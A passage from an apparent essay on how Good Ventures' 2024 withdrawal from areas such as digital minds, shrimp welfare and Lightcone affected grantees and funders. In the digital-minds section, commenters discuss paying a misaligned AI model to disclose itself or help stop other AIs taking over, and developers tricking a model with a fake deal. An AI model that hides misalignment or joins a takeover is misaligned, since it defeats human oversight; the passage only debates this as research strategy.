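| Political attacks | Critics' totals run from $1B to $5.9B | Ideas and concentrated influence | Hardly, because critics attacked the field's central concern |

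The labels are rough. FTX was a case of fraud for Bankman-Fried but of association for everyone who had taken his money. Wytham Abbey also hurt the reputations of organisations that had never used it.

The commenter's claim holds up well for the separate scandals, none of which began with an alignment research project. It needs qualifying for the political attacks, because much of their ridicule was aimed at strange ideas. But Greenwood's dogs are a parody of the belief that very capable AI could kill everyone, which is why many funders support alignment research at all. A funder that rejected every eccentric theory of machine minds could therefore still be funding work that Greenwood finds absurd.

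### Research that nobody funded

We can't infer from these cases how dangerous strange research would be if funders backed more of it, because research that was never funded could not cause them a scandal. The clean record that people now cite as an argument against caution may therefore be a result of that caution.

The cases also don't show what share of each kind of grant led to scandal. One well-known purchase of a manor house caused a scandal, while funders have made many grants for unusual research. Buying a manor house therefore looks far riskier per grant, but a rate based on a single purchase means very little.

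Funders have backed enough odd research to partly test whether it damages their reputations. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, led to no controversy on the scale of the Wytham Abbey affair. That is mildly reassuring about mathematical research, but funders have less experience of paying for work on human enhancement or digital minds.

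## What followed when Good Ventures withdrew from some areas

In 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore digital minds research as a possible new area, but Good Ventures decided not to fund it. The decision was part of a wider withdrawal that the foundation announced that June. Other donors have since funded some of the work it left, and Good Ventures has changed its mind about some of the rest.

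### How large the cuts were

Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme. In the near term, it would also stay out of new areas by default. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

Alexander Berger, who led those staff, apologised to grantees for the surprise. He also announced a higher bar for grants that might take up much of the donors' time and energy, and expected his staff to face more constraints on what they could fund.

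The 5% figure understates the change because it counts grants that Good Ventures stopped making, but not new areas it declined to enter or proposals that failed to meet the higher bar. It also reveals little about how the cuts affected individual grantees. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which works to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, had been getting 80% to 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy.

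Neither organisation published a list of the areas. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, posted five months later, Tremlett (2024) asked grantees to describe their losses so that other donors could find the gaps. Others had already tried to piece together a list. One commenter named wild animals, all invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing. Oliver Habryka added anything politically right-leaning and efforts to build up the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning. He also guessed that most grants had become impossible in macrostrategy, the study of how present choices could affect the very distant future.

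### Leaving areas or blacklisting organisations

Habryka thought Good Ventures had misdescribed its policy. Good Ventures said it was concentrating on fewer areas, but he called the result a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions". His own organisation, Lightcone, couldn't get a grant even though it worked on AI safety.

The distinction matters most to an organisation that works in several areas. Suppose one spends $900,000 a year on AI safety and $100,000 on wild animals, all of it from Open Philanthropy. If the funder only stops funding the wild animal work, the organisation has to replace $100,000. If the funder refuses anyone who does such work, the organisation must replace the whole $1 million or drop the smaller project. Most would drop it, even if another donor had offered to pay for it.

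Habryka said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the stricter version to him, in which organisations that worked in an excluded area usually couldn't get any money, with occasional exceptions if the work was a very small part of what they did. He named Lightcone, two summer programmes called SPARC and ESPR, and some Czech groups as examples. He said others had received strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they started work in such an area. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but he invited people to check it with the staff.

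Dustin Moskovitz at first took the word "blacklist" as an accusation of lying. But he agreed that he had needed to cut in "broad strokes", because his attempts to remove only the troublesome grants had failed. Habryka accepted this explanation and said he wouldn't call the announcement a lie, though it could have made the policy clearer. They ended up roughly agreeing about what Good Ventures had done, but not about whether it was wise.

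Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had produced an unintended chilling effect, and he promised to try to reduce it. He said he was relying on Habryka's sense of what Open Philanthropy's staff felt because he didn't work in their office, so his admission doesn't independently confirm Habryka's account.

### Did a grant have to be obviously safe?

According to *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, Habryka claimed in a 2025 interview that a good project with little reputational risk could still fail to get funding because the low risk had to be obvious. Staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

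A rule like this could exclude far more work than the donors wanted to avoid. Suppose 10 of 100 unusual proposals would cause trouble. Staff can easily show that 40 of the other 90 are safe, but they would need a long conversation with the donors to make the case for the remaining 50. Without that conversation, they will turn down 60 proposals to avoid the 10 that would cause trouble.

Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own and sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. They called the podcast "pretty one sided" and said nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about that. Berger's earlier announcement supports part of the claim. He had said the donors' limited attention would constrain his staff, but not that staff were unable to ask for exceptions.

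Some listeners doubted that reputation was the right explanation. One commenter on *Bandwidth rules everything around me* suspected that Open Philanthropy couldn't judge unusual work and had started choosing projects that looked good on the surface. Another pointed to Moskovitz's sense of moral responsibility for what he funded, which could have ruled out a grant even if it carried no risk of bad press.

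### The argument over right-leaning work

The fiercest dispute was about politics. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund anyone even close to the right of centre. When someone repeated similar claims in reply to Tremlett, a senior figure in the movement answered, "This is false." Habryka complained that a denial without evidence left people nothing to discuss.

Other people offered counterexamples. Open Philanthropy had supported a Norwegian think tank's work with conservative politicians, three immigration projects at the Niskanen Center (which grew out of American libertarianism), and a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. Habryka replied that Norwegian politics was irrelevant. The American Conservative Union grant dated from 2021, so it wasn't evidence of what the funder would do after 2024. He also had an AI model search Open Philanthropy's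 list of 2024 grants for right-leaning American policy work, and it found none. This was a weak test, as he partly admitted, because the policy was only a few months old.

One person suggested in reply that the objection was narrower than Habryka thought. They attributed the funder's reluctance to racist views among some people the rationality community attracted, not to conservative politics in general. A donor could refuse to support such people on moral grounds even if nobody wrote about it.

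In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to correct misconceptions about what its catastrophic risks team would fund. A reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures where it mattered, and wondered whether the foundation was closed to right-of-centre policy work. In October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy, which suggests that it had been restrictive before, if not closed. Habryka's version may have been too sweeping, but the flat denial was probably misleading too.

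### Who paid instead

Good Ventures had hoped that other donors would take over. By November 2024 some had, according to the replies to Tremlett.

| Recipient | What it lost | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Support for research on wild animals | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Its main funder, from the end of 2025 | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
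| Rethink Priorities, a research group | Support for work on invertebrates and wild animals, and probably on digital minds | The Navigation Fund for insects, through 2026, and some short-term money for digital minds |
| Scientists studying insect sentience | Grants from Open Philanthropy | A new foundation, which had not replaced all the money |

These replacements were fast, but three of the four depended on one funder, the Navigation Fund. It gives away the fortune of Jed McCaleb, who Habryka thought was among the donors attracted by strange ideas. The grantees had exchanged one very large donor for another, whose commitments run out at the end of 2026, so Rethink Priorities was worried about the longer term.

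Only a handful of organisations that had lost funding replied to Tremlett's question. Perhaps few were badly affected, or some may have preferred not to complain publicly about the field's largest funder. Leaf, a programme for teenagers, also replied. It was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building for minors, though it's unclear whether that rule was connected to Good Ventures' decision.

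Even when a project finds a new donor, something else may go unfunded. Suppose Good Ventures stops paying for a strange project worth 1.5 units and spends the same sum on one worth 1.2. A second funder has been spending an equal sum on a project worth 1.3. Before the change, the two funders' projects were worth 2.8 units in total.

| What the second funder does | Total afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
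| Continues as before | 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5 | 0.3 lower |
| Drops its own project to rescue the strange one | 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 | 0.1 lower |
| Rescues the strange one with money it wouldn't otherwise have given | 1.2 + 1.3 + 1.5 = 4.0 | 1.2 higher |

The strange project survives in the last two cases, but in one of them the field still loses, because the loss shifts to another project that nobody connects with the withdrawal. Moskovitz was hoping for the last case. We can't tell from the replies to Tremlett what The Navigation Fund would otherwise have done with its money, so we don't know which case applies.

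### Digital minds as a test case

Moskovitz refused to fund digital minds research, though he did not think it worthless. He believed it needed little money at that stage. He hoped another donor would fund it and also take on the intellectual and public work of defending it, since he felt fully occupied with AI safety.

Habryka had already linked the subject to AI control, and another commenter on the 2024 announcement saw a more practical use for it. Developers might pay an AI model to reveal that it was misaligned, or to work for people anyway and help them stop other AI systems from taking over. To make a worthwhile offer, they would need to know what the model wanted, if anything. AI systems can't own property, so the commenter suggested giving money to a foundation run by people committed to honoring such offers.

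A sceptic replied that the model would probably suspect a trick, because its developers could retrain it once it admitted to being misaligned. They could also tamper with its internal workings to make it believe in a fake deal, which might be easier than offering a real deal that it would believe. The objection is serious, but answering it would require more research on what AI models want and what they can have reason to trust, so the subject remains relevant to alignment.

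Ozzie Gooen instead saw little reason to hurry work on AI welfare. He expected little or no AI suffering before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He also thought that early choices about AI welfare wouldn't be hard to reverse, and that AGI would make people much better at answering these questions.

One reply put the chance that his first point was right at about 75%, which its author didn't find very reassuring. The better answers might also arrive two years after AGI, when vast numbers of digital minds could already exist. Another commenter compared waiting to putting off questions about farm animals until factory farming had spread and become harder to reverse. Gooen thought the comparison failed because factory farming hadn't made anyone better at moral reasoning. They mainly disagreed about whether people could still change how they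 treated AI systems after building an economy around them. If they could, a year or two without funding would do little harm.

Good Ventures, the largest donor, stayed out of these areas for about 15 months. Before it returned, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund formed a consortium in 2025 to support research on digital minds. Longview issued another call for proposals in 2026. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would support work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended, and would consider some work in macrostrategy and futurism case by case.

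Berger gave no reason for the change. The consortium may have reduced the burden on Good Ventures, since other donors could now help explain the subject. Digital minds had also come to seem less eccentric. Anthropic started a research programme on "model welfare" in 2025 and later that year let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. Critics can still ridicule a company's concern for its software's feelings, but they can no longer present the subject as the personal interest of one couple.

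Berger didn't consider the reopening a huge change, because by then his staff were advising more donors and could direct good proposals elsewhere. This is some evidence that one donor's reluctance mattered less once there were more funders. The delay may still have done harm. Rethink Priorities had no long-term commitments for its digital minds work in late 2024, and a researcher choosing a career that year could easily have concluded that the subject had no future.

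### How Lightcone survived

Lightcone's case is less clear, because Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw its support before the 2024 announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* lists two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Habryka said Moskovitz grew more concerned about reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, so it is unclear whether this concern influenced the decision to make an exit grant.

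Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, later wrote that the staff never decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding because Good Ventures withdrew first. He didn't know what they would have chosen. He suspected that extra money for LessWrong had steeply diminishing returns, but he thought the site had been strongly positive for AI safety and that many readers could reasonably consider Lightcone among their best options for donations. His account is unusually direct evidence that a funder's staff didn't turn a project down for poor quality.

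Lightcone turned to individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 its conference venue, Lighthaven, earned about $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million. Lightcone spent a further $1.7 million on LessWrong and its other projects, and had to make a late interest payment of $1 million. Donations covered the gap of about $3.1 million.

Lightcone Infrastructure needed around $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to close it if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its donation page shows $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, and any gifts made by other routes would add to that. The average is about $21,000, so the organisation probably still depends on a few large donors.

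The Survival and Flourishing Fund was an imperfect replacement. A small circle of supporters kept Lightcone going, but their closeness to it limited how much they could give. About half of the fund's evaluators usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they were friends of the staff. The fund offered to add 12.5% to donations, half the rate Lightcone had applied for. The other half went towards repaying an advance that Jaan Tallinn had made to help Lightcone settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate.

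Habryka said that lack of money slowed Lightcone's work on software to help donors choose grants, the work most likely to bring in the new donors Good Ventures wanted. Lightcone released the software in 2026 as Lightcone Commons, and complains on the Commons website that funders "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees". Lightcone takes a 3% fee. Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped supporting Lightcone, planned to give roughly $5 million through the first Commons round, which would bring Lightcone about $150,000 in fees.

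In late 2025, after the reopening, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy's successor still seemed to have a blacklist that kept it from recommending grants to Lightcone. Berger's update hadn't mentioned the rationality community, wild animals or invertebrates.

### Did Good Ventures gain a better reputation?

The withdrawal doesn't seem to have protected the movement's image much. Good Ventures decided to leave shrimp welfare in 2024, and the Navigation Fund agreed that year to replace the money. In 2026, the White House accused effective altruists of putting shrimp before families, an attack on the whole movement. Donors can't easily improve the movement's image by withdrawing while the work continues, because the more completely others replace the money, the less the image changes.

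Good Ventures also gave up a share of the credit for what its former grantees did next. In 2025 Lightcone designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about very capable AI. The site drew about 10 million page views that year. Habryka thought the scenario's timelines were too short, but he credited it with making many people take the risks seriously.

Another Lightcone project supports the opposite conclusion. In October 2025 Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how to reform the Democratic Party. The report's team asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer saying that they had hired it for its skill and did not endorse its other activities or philosophical views. This distancing is the kind of political harm that Moskovitz had worried about.

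He may also have gained the time and peace of mind he wanted, though outsiders can't measure that. His critics might have found more to use against him in the attacks of 2026 if he had still been funding shrimp welfare and Lightcone. But many of them were attacking Good Ventures' role as the main source of money for AI safety, which hadn't changed.
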